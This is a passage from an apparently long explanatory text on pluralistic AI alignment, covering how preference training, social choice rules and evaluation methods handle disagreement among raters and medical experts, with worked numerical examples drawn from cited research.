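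Here, how often the chatbot gives the majority's reply depends on a technical setting and on its behaviour before training. It may give that reply nearly every time without anyone having decided that the minority should have so little influence, though a team could also decide that this is right.

In practice, the reward model may lose information about the disagreement even earlier. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets in which several people had compared each pair of replies. Annotators had diverging preferences on 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. Standard reward models gave similar gaps to disputed pairs and to pairs on which people agreed, even when trained on every individual vote. The formula predicts a smaller gap for disputed pairs, but a model can produce one only if it can identify from the text which pairs people will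 dispute.

### How hidden differences become a Borda count

When three or more replies are being compared, preference training can favour one that most people don't prefer. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) examined what happens when the data leave out something that affects people's choices, which they call hidden context. It could be which psychiatrist made the comparison, or whether the instructions asked for the more helpful reply or the safer one.

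They proved that the fitted rewards rank the replies by their Borda count, a voting score named after an eighteenth-century French mathematician. The Borda count of a reply is the average share of people who prefer it to each alternative. Suppose 51 raters rank three replies A, B, C, and 49 rank them B, C, A:

| Reply | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
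| A | – | 51% | 51% | 51% |
| B | 49% | – | 100% | 74.5% |
| C | 49% | 0% | – | 24.5% |

Training favours B, although a majority of raters prefers A to B. If the developer collects equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best-fitting reward for B is about 0.71 higher than the reward for A. That gap implies that 67% of raters prefer B to A, when only 49% do. If the chatbot starts out equally likely to give each answer and the penalty weight is 0.1, it would give B about 99.9% of the time after training.

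Including C causes this result, even though nobody ranks it first. Everyone prefers B to C, and the model can fit such a strong preference only by raising B's reward, which also raises it relative to A. If the developer had compared only A with B, A would have won.

The raters who prefer A could also change the outcome by lying. If all 51 claimed to rank the replies A, C, B, then B's average would fall to 49% and A would win with 51%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people have a reason to misreport their answers if they know how the system combines them.

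B may be an acceptable choice, because everyone ranks it first or second, while 49 people rank A last. But a team that wants a compromise should choose it knowingly. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons and a reward model that can give any reply any score. Real training meets these conditions only roughly, so the ranking may differ.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) adds that modelling different groups separately doesn't remove this problem. Somebody still has to choose a rule for combining the separate predictions, and that rule can have its own faults.

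Borda counts also don't measure how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school leavers on college, whose users say whether they want to hear about a grant for low-income students. Suppose 80% come from richer families and lose one point of benefit from reading about it, while the other 20% gain ten. The average gain is $0.2(10) - 0.8(1) = 1.2$ points per user, but four in five vote against the information, so the reward model learns to leave it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proposes also recording how long people take to choose, because in its model of decision-making, people tend to choose faster when their preference is stronger.

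### Predicting a spread of rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is to give each reply a distribution of rewards instead of a single score. They call this distributional preference learning. In one version, the model predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each reply, and the probability that a rater prefers A to B is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

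where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the other version, the model assigns probabilities to a fixed set of reward levels, so it can represent a reply that half the raters love and half hate. A wide spread marks a reply whose value seems to depend on who is judging it, or on what they were asked.

They tested both versions on a dataset from Anthropic in which raters had judged half the comparisons for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. For the version with a mean and a standard deviation, the replies themselves accounted for 89% of the variation in rewards on only the helpfulness data and 77% on only the harmlessness data. This fell to 53% on the combined data, so the method had detected that the data mixed two standards.

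The researchers then used pairs of replies to "jailbreaks", prompts that try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. They counted how often each reward model preferred the harmful reply.

| Reward model trained on the combined data | Preferred the harmful reply | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, using a low estimate | 20.3% | 66.4% |
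| Fixed reward levels | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed reward levels, using a low estimate | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a spread did not by itself make the reward model safer. Both versions did worse than the ordinary model until the researchers scored each reply by the bottom 1% of its distribution, which penalises any reply that some raters would strongly reject. The researchers tested the reward models but did not train a chatbot with them.

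Later work supports the idea but has found problems with what it can measure. Zhang and colleagues' reward models, which predict distributions, separated disputed pairs from agreed ones better than standard models did, scoring 0.16 higher on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) proved that comparisons don't determine unique means and spreads. For example, rewards with means of 2 and 1 and spreads of 1 predict that 76% of raters prefer the first reply, and so do rewards with means of 20 and 10 and spreads of 10.

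Multiplying everything by ten doesn't change which reply has the wider spread, but in later training it has the same effect as cutting the penalty weight to a tenth. A more basic problem is that one pair of replies yields only one share of votes, which isn't enough to work out two means and two spreads without evidence from other pairs.

Fang and colleagues therefore add two questions about each reply on its own, such as whether it is at least acceptable and whether it is good. If the two thresholds are set at 0 and 1, a reply that 84% of raters call acceptable and 50% call good has a mean of 1 and a spread of about 1. A reply that 60% call acceptable and 40% call good has a mean of 0.5 and a spread of about 2, so people disagree about it more. The method improved results on four datasets, but Fang and colleagues took the extra labels from other reward models and LLM judges. A team that wants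 to know how much its experts differ should ask the experts these questions.

Comparing replies two at a time can also hide how raters rank the full set. If half the raters rank three replies A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, every comparison splits 50–50. The same happens if half rank them A, C, B and half rank them B, C, A, but everyone now puts C second instead of B. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that anonymous comparisons can't identify hidden types of rater, and that a team needs rankings of three or more replies to do so.

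A single anonymous vote cannot separate lasting views from passing ones. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that asking the same people the same questions again solves this. If 60% of people always choose A and the rest always choose B, everyone will give the same answer twice. If each person chooses A at random 60% of the time, only 52% will. They also show that a "neither" option reveals how many votes came from people who had no preference but had to choose. They checked these results only on simulated data.

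### Too few experts

All these methods learn from a distribution of judgements, and critics can fairly say that three experts are too few to show one reliably. If two out of three pass a reply, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all similar experts who would pass it runs from about 9% to 99%.

| Experts who pass the reply | 95% interval for the wider group |
|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 9% to 99% |
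| 8 of 10 | 44% to 97% |
| 16 of 20 | 56% to 94% |
| 80 of 100 | 71% to 87% |

Small panels also hide disagreement. If 70% of psychiatrists would pass a reply and 30% would fail it, three chosen at random will all agree 37% of the time.

Even with few judgements per item, a model can learn how experts divide, because it learns from many items at once. For example, a different group of three psychiatrists might judge each of 200 replies that lack a disclaimer. Three votes are too few to estimate the split on any one reply, but the 600 votes together show fairly well how psychiatrists divide over such replies. This doesn't work if the same three psychiatrists judge all 200, because the team then learns a lot about those three but very little about anyone else.

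A team can check whether a prediction relies too heavily on one expert by retraining the model without that expert. If the predicted share favouring replies without a disclaimer falls from 67% to 40%, the original figure depended largely on that person. Agreement among simulated juries is a poor check, because the program draws all of them from the same annotators.

### Mistakes that look like views

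A model that preserves every judgement also preserves accidental errors. If each expert gives the wrong one of two answers 10% of the time, a unanimous item will appear to have a 10% minority, and a real division of 80–20 will look like 74–26. Zhang and colleagues examined samples of disputed pairs and found that errors in the replies, which some annotators may have missed or judged less serious, contributed to 14% of the disputes in one dataset and 24% in the other. The researchers' classifications of the causes agreed only moderately, with kappas of just under 0.6.

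Perspectivists don't have to keep every label. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) recommends quality checks that don't penalise disagreement, such as control items on which nobody should reasonably differ. Bazaid and Zubiaga included 450 such items, on which their annotators averaged 98.3%. When annotators labelled 96 comments a second time, they repeated their earlier answer on 93.4% of them. Any two annotators differed on about 23% of all comments, so slips probably explain only a minority of the disagreement in that dataset.

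When some of the expert ratings are mistakes, the model will predict a minority view even on undisputed items. A 10% "fail" vote on a reply that correctly gives the emergency number is more likely to reflect careless clicking than a difference in psychiatric opinion. Another sign of error is that the minority shrinks when the same experts rate the items again.

### A panel that represents only itself

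A precise distribution can still describe the wrong people. Fleisig and colleagues point out that workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where researchers often recruit annotators, are younger and more often white than Americans overall. If a few people do most of the labelling, the dataset may mainly contain their opinions. Expert panels can be just as narrow, since a hospital that recruits a panel from its own staff may get people who trained in the same place.

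A majority label from the same panel has the same fault, and it also hides the minority's judgements. But people may read a predicted share such as "70% of psychiatrists" as a survey of the profession. The team should instead specify the panel, for example "70% of twelve psychiatrists at one hospital".

Recruiting by demographic group solves only part of the problem. Fleisig and colleagues cite research on hate speech in which race helped predict people's labels but gender and education didn't. In that research, people's use of social media and their views on toxic content helped a great deal. For a panel of psychiatrists, where they trained and which patients they treat may matter more than age or sex. Asking more of the few people from a small group also takes up their time, and they may get nothing in return.

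To test whether a group label is useful, a team can leave out one member, train the model on the others and predict the missing person's judgements. If these predictions are no more accurate than the whole panel's average, the label gives the designer no real control over whose views a jury represents. The team also needs judgements from outside the panel. If the model predicts a 70% pass rate for a set of replies but clinicians at several other hospitals pass only 40% of them, its predictions apply only to the first hospital's panel and shouldn't guide a system used elsewhere.

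## Deciding what the system does when experts differ

Even if a model correctly predicts that 70% of a hospital's psychiatrists would approve a chatbot's reply and 30% would not, the chatbot still has to either send the reply or withhold it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that representing people's differences doesn't determine what a system should do with them. A developer could give everyone equal weight, protect whoever would be worst off, pick at random or let the user choose, and each of these rules reflects a different idea of fairness.

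### A referral on which two doctors disagree

Suppose a program advises people with a symptom of some illness on whether to see a specialist. One doctor on its panel thinks missing the illness is 10 times as bad as a needless referral. Under the formula from the biopsy example, $p > 1/(1+L)$ with $L = 10$, that doctor refers anyone whose chance of illness is above 1/11, or about 9%. A second doctor thinks a miss is only twice as bad as a needless referral, perhaps because the illness develops slowly and the patient can come back. She refers anyone whose chance is above 1/3, or about 33%.

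Suppose both doctors agree that a patient has a 20% chance of illness. Only the first would refer. With 1,000 such patients, referring everyone produces 800 needless referrals, and referring nobody misses 200 illnesses. The first doctor considers those misses as bad as 2,000 needless referrals, and the second considers them as bad as 400. If 20% is the best estimate anyone can get, more research on these patients won't settle the disagreement, so somebody has to decide how many needless referrals are as bad as one missed illness.

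Splitting the difference doesn't avoid that decision, because there is more than one way to split it:

| Whose standard | Cost of a miss | Refer above | Patient at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doctor | 10 | 9.1% | Refer |
| Second doctor | 2 | 33.3% | Don't refer |
| Average of their costs | 6 | 14.3% | Refer |
| Average of their thresholds | 3.7 | 21.2% | Don't refer |

### Matching the behaviour to the case

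Below 9% and above 33%, the doctors give the same advice even though they weigh the possible errors differently, so the program can give that advice. The program can also give a single answer to a factual question that has a best estimate, provided it shows how uncertain the estimate is.

When the patient's chance of illness is between 9% and 33%, the program should first check whether it is missing information. Suppose 70% of people with the illness have night sweats, and 20% of people without it do. If the patient says she has them, her chance of illness rises from 20% to 47%. If she says she doesn't, it falls to just under 9%. Either way, the two doctors now agree on what to advise her, although they still disagree about how bad it is to miss a case. The physicians in HealthBench disagreed about twice as often when a question lacked context, so it is probably worth checking for missing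 information early. But a question wastes the patient's time if no answer could change the advice.

If no question helps, the program could present both recommendations and the reasons for them. This is appropriate when the patient has time to think and will bear most of the consequences herself. She may know that she would worry for months without a scan, or that she can't easily take a day off work.

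Specialist appointments are limited, however, and a needless referral can delay somebody else's treatment, so the hospital has a reason to set the standard itself. It might count a miss as five times as bad as a needless referral and refer everyone whose risk is above 1/6, or about 17%. Patients with the same risk would then get the same advice, and they would know which rule to contest. Where other people's interests are less at stake, the user can choose the standard, as when a clinic decides whether its chatbot should repeat a disclaimer in every reply.

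Passing the case to a person makes sense if that person can do something the program can't, such as examine the patient or authorise an exception. If a nurse receives the same 20% estimate and no guidance on how serious each possible mistake would be, the patient's treatment will depend on who is on duty.

### Three forms of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defined three ways for a model to reflect more than one point of view. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still uses these definitions.

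**Overton pluralism** takes its name from the Overton window, the range of political ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question. For the patient at 20%, it would explain why some doctors would refer her now and others would wait.

Sorensen and colleagues' definition of "reasonable" is too loose to use in medicine as it stands. They count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. If a fifth of the public thought that antibiotics cure colds, that belief could count as reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues allow developers to add restrictions, for example on safety grounds, so a medical team could require some evidence for every answer it includes.

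Developers have begun to train models to give a range of answers. An earlier system combined a general model with several models that each represented a particular community, and needed another model to summarise their answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains one small model to give the range directly.

**Steerable pluralism** means that a model faithfully adopts a view when someone directs it to. The hospital could instruct it to treat a miss as five times as bad as a needless referral, and it would then refer the patient at 20%. But a model that referred everybody would also refer this patient, without following the policy. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), which studies how well models follow organisations' own policies, similarly found that in one domain, models with similar accuracy differed greatly in how closely they followed the organisation's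 way of deciding. The hospital therefore needs to test the model on patients on both sides of its threshold and check that it uses the right reasons.

**Distributional pluralism** means that a model gives each answer as often as a stated population would. If 70% of doctors would refer our patient, the model would refer a random 70% of patients exactly like her. No one could explain to the other 30% why they weren't referred. The model would also agree with a randomly chosen doctor only 58% of the time ($0.7^2 + 0.3^2$), whereas a program that always referred would agree 70% of the time.

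Rare but dangerous advice is a worse problem. If 1% of the population would give it, a model that answered the question a million times would give it about 10,000 times. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that this form can repeat harmful opinions and that its randomness is undesirable when a model's behaviour needs tight control. They recommend it for simulating a population, for instance to try out a survey. A hospital could use it to predict how its panel would divide. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) offers a training method, with mathematical guarantees, that makes each answer's probability proportional to its estimated support. However, a better match to the population wouldn't make random referrals fairer.

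### What social choice theory adds

Social choice theory studies how to combine individual preferences into a group decision. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should use the theory to decide whom to ask, what to ask them and how to combine the answers. They expect the result to be fairer, more accurate on factual questions and more widely accepted. Developers already combine preferences, often without choosing a rule, because ordinary preference training behaves like a voting rule called the Borda count.

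The choice of voting rule can decide the outcome. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options. Suppose the voters are clinicians deciding whether a chatbot should urge a distressed user to seek emergency help (A), explain several sources of help (B) or hand the conversation to a person (C).

| Clinicians | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
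| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda count, with two points for a first choice and one for a second, gives C 25 points, B 24 and A 20, so C wins. Under instant runoff, C drops out because it has the fewest first choices, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time. A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. These results form a cycle, so the rule drops the narrowest win, A's over B, and B comes first.

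Whichever option the hospital picks, a majority of its clinicians would have preferred one of the others, so in this case the hospital cannot decide by doing what most experts want.

In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule can completely avoid such trouble. He wanted a rule that turns any set of individual rankings into a consistent overall ranking. It should put A above B if everybody does, and it should decide between A and B only from how people rank those two. With three or more options, the only way to meet all these requirements is to copy one person's ranking and ignore everyone else's. Most practical rules give up the last requirement, so adding a third reply can change which of the first two wins.

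The theorem is less of an obstacle than it may sound. With only two options, such as refer or don't refer, a majority vote meets all of Arrow's conditions (apart from ties). The theorem also concerns rankings, and a team can ask the doctors for information that a ranking leaves out, such as how many times worse a miss is. The team still has to choose how to combine the doctors' numbers, as the two averages in the referral example showed.

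Social choice theory can also reveal smaller faults. Suppose 52% of clinicians favour a reply that urges emergency help and 48% favour one that continues the conversation. If the developer adds a reworded copy of the first reply, its supporters may split evenly between the two versions, 26% each, and the less popular reply then wins a vote on first choices. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that language models often produce many versions of one answer, and that standard reward models are sensitive to these near-copies. They describe a remedy that gives less weight to replies that closely resemble others, though someone has to decide how similar replies must be for this to apply.

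Averaging scores also gives people a reason to exaggerate. A clinician who thinks a reply deserves a 3, and expects two colleagues to give it a 6, can lower the mean from 5 to 4 by reporting a 0. The median would be 6 either way. Conitzer and colleagues recommend considering such incentives in advance, because every reasonable voting rule sometimes rewards a dishonest vote.

Halpern and colleagues also discuss maximal lotteries, which choose among replies at random when majority preferences form a cycle. The probabilities are set so that no other reply, or mixture of replies, would beat the lottery on average. For the 23 clinicians, the lottery would pick B 64% of the time, A 27% and C only 9%, although C won the Borda count. Under certain assumptions, no method that uses anonymous comparisons has a better guarantee against a large loss of average benefit. A lottery may suit a writing assistant,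 but a hospital would struggle to justify using one to decide how to respond to someone at risk of suicide.

A language model shouldn't choose the rule by default. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) tested three models that made joint recommendations for groups of users. The experiments varied whether the users kept authority over the rule, delegated it to the model or left open who would choose. When the models did make a recommendation, the rule that fitted their choices varied between models and between sets of preferences. A hospital that wants a particular rule should therefore write it down.

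### Rules that protect minorities

A system that applies the same rule thousands of times can overrule the same people every time. *The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in systems that rank items by a weighted sum of their features. A hospital might use one to decide which flagged conversations a clinician reads first. Suppose 70% of its staff want to start with users in the most immediate danger, and the other 30% want to start with those whose problems are at an early stage, when help may do the most good.

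We can draw each group's weights as an arrow. Two groups with nearly opposite priorities then have arrows that are, say, 170° apart. If the items are spread evenly in all directions, groups whose arrows are $\theta$ degrees apart rank a random pair of items in the same order with probability $1 - \theta/180$. The usual method, averaging the weights, gives an arrow about 7° from the majority's. The resulting ranking agrees with the majority on 96% of pairs and with the minority on just under 10%.

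Baharav and colleagues propose the angular mean instead, which minimises the average squared angle to everyone's arrow. In this example it lies 51° from the majority and 119° from the minority, so it matches the majority on 72% of pairs and the minority on 34%. Assuming items are spread evenly in all directions, Baharav and colleagues prove that, over many rankings, each group gets agreement at least in proportion to its share of the population. No fixed set of weights can guarantee this within every batch, but the shortfall shrinks quickly as batches grow.

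The angular mean's advantage may rarely matter in practice. On three real datasets, people's preferences were similar enough for every method to treat minorities proportionally. The angular mean did clearly better only after the researchers selected more divided groups, and a rule that could adjust itself for each batch did better still.

Proportional influence is also the wrong aim for a factual dispute. If the 30% are mistaken about which users are in danger, following them on a third of pairs will delay urgent help. Even when the dispute is about priorities, tailoring a system to small groups has risks. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* lists as an unsolved problem how to protect minorities without personalising too much or letting people manipulate the models built for particular groups.

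### Sending contested cases to people

Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz (2024), in *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection*, built a system that uses predicted disagreement to decide when a human moderator should step in. They trained and tested it on about 388,000 online comments, each of which at least 10 people had labelled as toxic or not. If $a$ is the share who called a comment toxic, its disagreement score is

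$$d = 1 - 2\,|a - 0.5|$$

This is 0 when everyone agrees, 0.4 for an eight-to-two split and 1 for an even split.

The model predicts both the majority label and the disagreement score. Villate-Castillo and colleagues used separate comments to set a margin of error for each prediction, meant to include the true value 90% of the time. A moderator reviews a comment if the margin includes both labels, or if the upper end of the margin for disagreement is above a threshold the moderators choose.

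Learning to predict disagreement improved the labels only slightly. In the best version, the F1 score, which reflects both missed toxic comments and false alarms, rose from 71.6 to 72.5 out of 100. Among comments referred for review because the label was uncertain, the model would have been wrong on up to about 42%, compared with 41% for a model that didn't predict disagreement. Under the referral formula, reviewing these comments is worthwhile if a wrong automatic decision is at least 1.4 times as bad as a needless review.

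Predicting disagreement found more contested comments than relying on a model's uncertainty about the label, but it also flagged many uncontested ones. Label uncertainty alone could find at most about 45% of contested comments. When set to catch 85%, the system that predicted disagreement flagged 55% to 65% of uncontested comments, depending on the version. Other versions caught 95%, with false-alarm rates from 40% to 80%. If 300 of 1,000 comments are contested, a system that catches 85% of them and wrongly flags 60% of the rest would send moderators 675 comments.

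The annotators were crowd workers, so the results may not carry over to clinicians. A prediction also counted as wrong if it differed from the majority's label, which may not be a mistake when annotators disagree about a comment. The test compared predictions with existing labels and did not include working moderators, so it can't show whether moderators would have made better decisions.

A hospital that copies the design should give its reviewers the experts' reasons and the hospital's own standard along with each case. Otherwise a reviewer who shares psychiatrist C's view of disclaimers will reject replies that a colleague who shares psychiatrist A's view would send.

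### OpenAI's published rules

OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, explains that models should follow a chain of command, which includes the Spec itself and applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers who build on its models, and users. Models should follow it even when some people might disagree with the result. OpenAI doesn't want models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, because OpenAI would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

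For the referral program, this approach would let the hospital decide how heavily to weigh a miss. But OpenAI keeps some decisions for itself. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, lists the rule headings of the 2025 version, which include trying to prevent imminent real-world harm and not encouraging self-harm. A hospital whose psychiatrists wanted the chatbot to intervene less could adjust it only within those limits.

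Other headings in the 2025 Model Spec are defaults, labelled by who can change them. By default, models give information but not regulated advice, such as medical advice, and a developer can change this. Models also take an objective point of view and present perspectives from across a spectrum of opinion by default, and users can change both of these settings. According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update*, the 2025 version also forbids models from steering users by leaving out key perspectives, so an answer about climate policy should cover both economic and environmental arguments.

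These rules support showing a range on matters of opinion, but the headings don't mention experts who disagree about a patient. A hospital would be wise to write its own instruction on which of these disputes the model may describe to patients and which it must settle by the hospital's standard.

OpenAI also checks how well its models follow the Spec, using a set of tests presented in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026). A good result would show that a model applies the rule, but clinicians could still object to the rule itself.

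### Objections to showing the range

Someone who writes that they have taken too many tablets needs one clear instruction. A reply comparing three schools of psychiatry would waste time and leave a hard decision to someone poorly placed to make it. This is a strong objection to using Overton pluralism in every conversation.

The team can settle the dispute between experts before the conversation starts. Its clinicians can consider the full range of views when they write the standard, and a user in crisis then gets the one step it recommends. The range becomes useful to the user later, for example when choosing between kinds of therapy. Even in a crisis, the reply should offer an alternative if the first step fails, because some users have already rung the crisis line and found it useless. The system still has to recognise a crisis, which is difficult. If it treats too many conversations as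 crises, it will withhold choices from people who could have used them.

Another objection is that listing views makes weak ones look as respectable as strong ones. Sorensen and colleagues recognise this danger of false balance and suggest stating how much support or certainty each answer has. They add that the language models of 2024 were bad at this. A developer can supply figures from a named panel, such as "18 of 20 cardiologists at this hospital", instead of relying on the model's estimate.

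Those figures help only if readers know what they measure. On a factual question, 18 votes to 2 may reflect a mistake that the 18 learned from the same textbook, so the system's answer should also describe the evidence. On a question of priorities, the vote shows how common each view is among the experts, but a patient can't learn from it which view matches her own priorities.

Requiring a minimum level of support, which Sorensen and colleagues mention as one way to filter out unreasonable answers, works badly with small panels. If the minimum is 10%, a lone dissenter on a panel of three passes even if she chose her answer by mistake. On a panel of 20, a specialist would be excluded if she were the only one to notice a privacy risk. The team should therefore read the experts' reasons before it removes a view. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* recommends that developers also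 report what their limits exclude, who set them and whether they silence some groups more than others.

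## Testing a system without an agreed answer key

Once a hospital has decided how its chatbot should handle disputes among psychiatrists, it still has to test the chatbot, and the usual test scores it against the majority's answers. In a hypothetical test, five experts mark each item pass or fail, and they are unanimous on half the items and split three to two on the rest. A system that always gives the majority answer would match a randomly chosen expert on every unanimous item and 60% of the split ones, or 80% overall. Two randomly chosen experts would match each other on only 70% of items, because just four of the ten possible pairs agree on a split item.

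The system looks better than the experts even though it has no more expertise than they do, as may have happened with GPT-4 on MT-Bench. It looks better still when the answer key is the experts' majority vote, because it scores 100% and the average expert scores 80%. If the same two experts dissent every time the experts split, each of them scores 50% and the other three score 100%. A reader who saw only those scores would conclude that two of the five were bad at their jobs.

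### Separate results for agreed and contested items

The cheapest remedy is to report one score for the items on which the experts agreed and another for the rest. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, did this with 500 chest X-rays from a dataset called CheXpert. Five radiologists' votes made up the answer key. Three other radiologists, who had no part in the key, took the same test as several AI models. These are the results for Google's Gemini 3:

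| Finding | Votes in the key | X-rays | Gemini 3 correct | Radiologists correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 3–2 | 142 | 63% | 66% |
| | 5–0 | 162 | 91% | 98% |
| | All | 500 | 75% | 81% |
| Lung opacity | 3–2 | 106 | 59% | 62% |
| | 5–0 | 269 | 89% | 96% |
| | All | 500 | 81% | 86% |
| Support devices, such as tubes | 3–2 | 50 | 62% | 67% |
| | 5–0 | 345 | 72% | 98% |
| | All | 500 | 72% | 93% |

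The model came within five points of the radiologists for every finding on the most contested X-rays, but fell 26 points behind them on support devices on the unanimous ones. Radiologists hardly ever get support devices wrong when the picture is clear.

Elangovan and colleagues explain the narrowing with a rule. If a share $p$ of experts backs the majority answer, another expert from the same population will match it with probability $p$. Nobody can be expected to score much above 60% on items that split three to two, and a coin toss scores 50%, so these items do little to distinguish a good radiologist from a guesser. The three extra radiologists averaged 63% on such items across the findings. Contested items can also reverse a ranking. The older Gemini 2.5 scored higher than Gemini 3 on them but lower on the unanimous ones.

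Small groups of items need care. Medical tests often report F1, which ignores correct "healthy" answers:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ counts the cases a system found, $FP$ its false alarms and $FN$ the cases it missed. For enlarged hearts, Gemini 3's overall F1 was 0.66, close to the radiologists' 0.68, but on the unanimous X-rays it was 0.35 against their 0.70. Only about six of those 162 X-rays showed an enlarged heart. The published figures fit a model that found four of the six and raised 13 false alarms, so the gap reflects a tendency to report enlarged hearts in healthy people. The number of false alarms shows this more clearly than the F1 does.

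A team should keep the items that experts disagree on in its test set, since they include many of the hard cases. It can check the system's answers to them against the rule it chose for those items, such as the hospital's threshold for referrals.

### Scoring against the distribution

A team that wants the system to predict how experts divide can score its predictions with cross-entropy, the quantity that training on soft labels reduces. If three systems are tested on the five experts' test and all favour the majority answer on every item, each scores 100% against a majority key.

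| Probability given to the majority answer | Agreed items | Contested items | Average | Above the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% on every item | 0.01 | 1.85 | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| 80% on every item | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| 95% if agreed, 60% if contested | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.03 |

A lower score is better. The first system scores badly because it assigns a 1% probability to an answer that 40% of the experts chose. The second has the right average confidence but, unlike the third, doesn't distinguish contested items from uncontested ones.

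Even a perfect prediction scores 0.67 on an item that splits experts three to two, so every system scores worse on a test with many contested items. The last column gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the score minus that minimum. It is zero for a perfect prediction and easier to compare between tests.

Many chatbots answer in words without giving a probability. A tester can estimate one by asking the same question ten times and counting the answers. If all ten answers are "pass" and one expert said "fail", the score is infinite, but adding one imaginary answer of each kind to the count prevents this. The experts' 60% is also a rough estimate when it comes from five people, so small differences in these scores mean little.

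### Accepting every defensible answer

A more lenient test counts any answer that the experts found defensible as correct. Accepting any answer that at least one expert gave is simpler, but it rewards guessing. Under that rule, a system that guessed at random in the five-expert test would be right on half of the agreed items and all of the contested ones. It would score 75%, which is higher than the rate at which two experts match each other.

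It is better to ask each expert to mark every answer they would accept than to ask them to choose only one. An expert who fails a reply may think a pass is also reasonable, or may think it would be a serious mistake, and a single vote doesn't distinguish the two. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a team ignores this difference and then has to choose an LLM judge.

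An invented case shows the problem. Clinicians and two LLM judges label 100 chatbot replies as safe or unsafe:

| Replies | Answers clinicians would accept | Clinicians' single choice | Judge X's choice | Judge Y's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| 30 | Safe or unsafe | Safe | Unsafe | Safe |
| 10 | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 10 | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Safe |

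Judge Y matches the clinicians' single choices 90% of the time and Judge X 70%, so the usual method selects Y. But suppose both judges are asked for every acceptable answer, and X gives the same answers as the clinicians while Y gives only its original choice. If the hospital wants to block any reply that could reasonably be called unsafe, X makes the right decision on all 100 replies. Y makes the right decision on 60 and lets through ten replies that every clinician would call unsafe.

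Guerdan and colleagues separate three reasons why recorded ratings vary. Raters may really read an item differently, they may slip, or they may find two answers reasonable and have to pick one. In their model the shares of recorded choices are

$$O = F\,E\,\theta$$

where $\theta$ is how common each set of acceptable answers is among careful raters, $E$ describes slips, and $F$ describes how people pick one answer from a set. Many different values of $\theta$ can produce the same $O$, so the recorded choices can't determine what the raters would have accepted.

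Researchers tested nine commercial LLMs as judges on 11 rating tasks. For each task, they picked a judge using the usual measures of agreement and compared it with the one picked by their own method, which uses the full sets of acceptable answers. The judges picked by the usual measures performed up to 31% worse at the work judges are used for, such as filtering outputs or estimating how many have a given fault.

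An earlier version with eight models, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, gives details of individual tasks. On one test of whether summaries read fluently, a common measure ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo on that basis added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries. Both models are long out of date, but the mechanism does not depend on their age.

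The 31% is a worst case from a simulation. The existing datasets recorded only one choice per person, so Guerdan and colleagues tested a range of assumptions about what else people would have accepted. They took the range from the LLMs. On the fluency test, a model that had rejected a summary had a 10% to 53% chance of also accepting the opposite answer, depending on the model. Real clinicians might fall outside that range.

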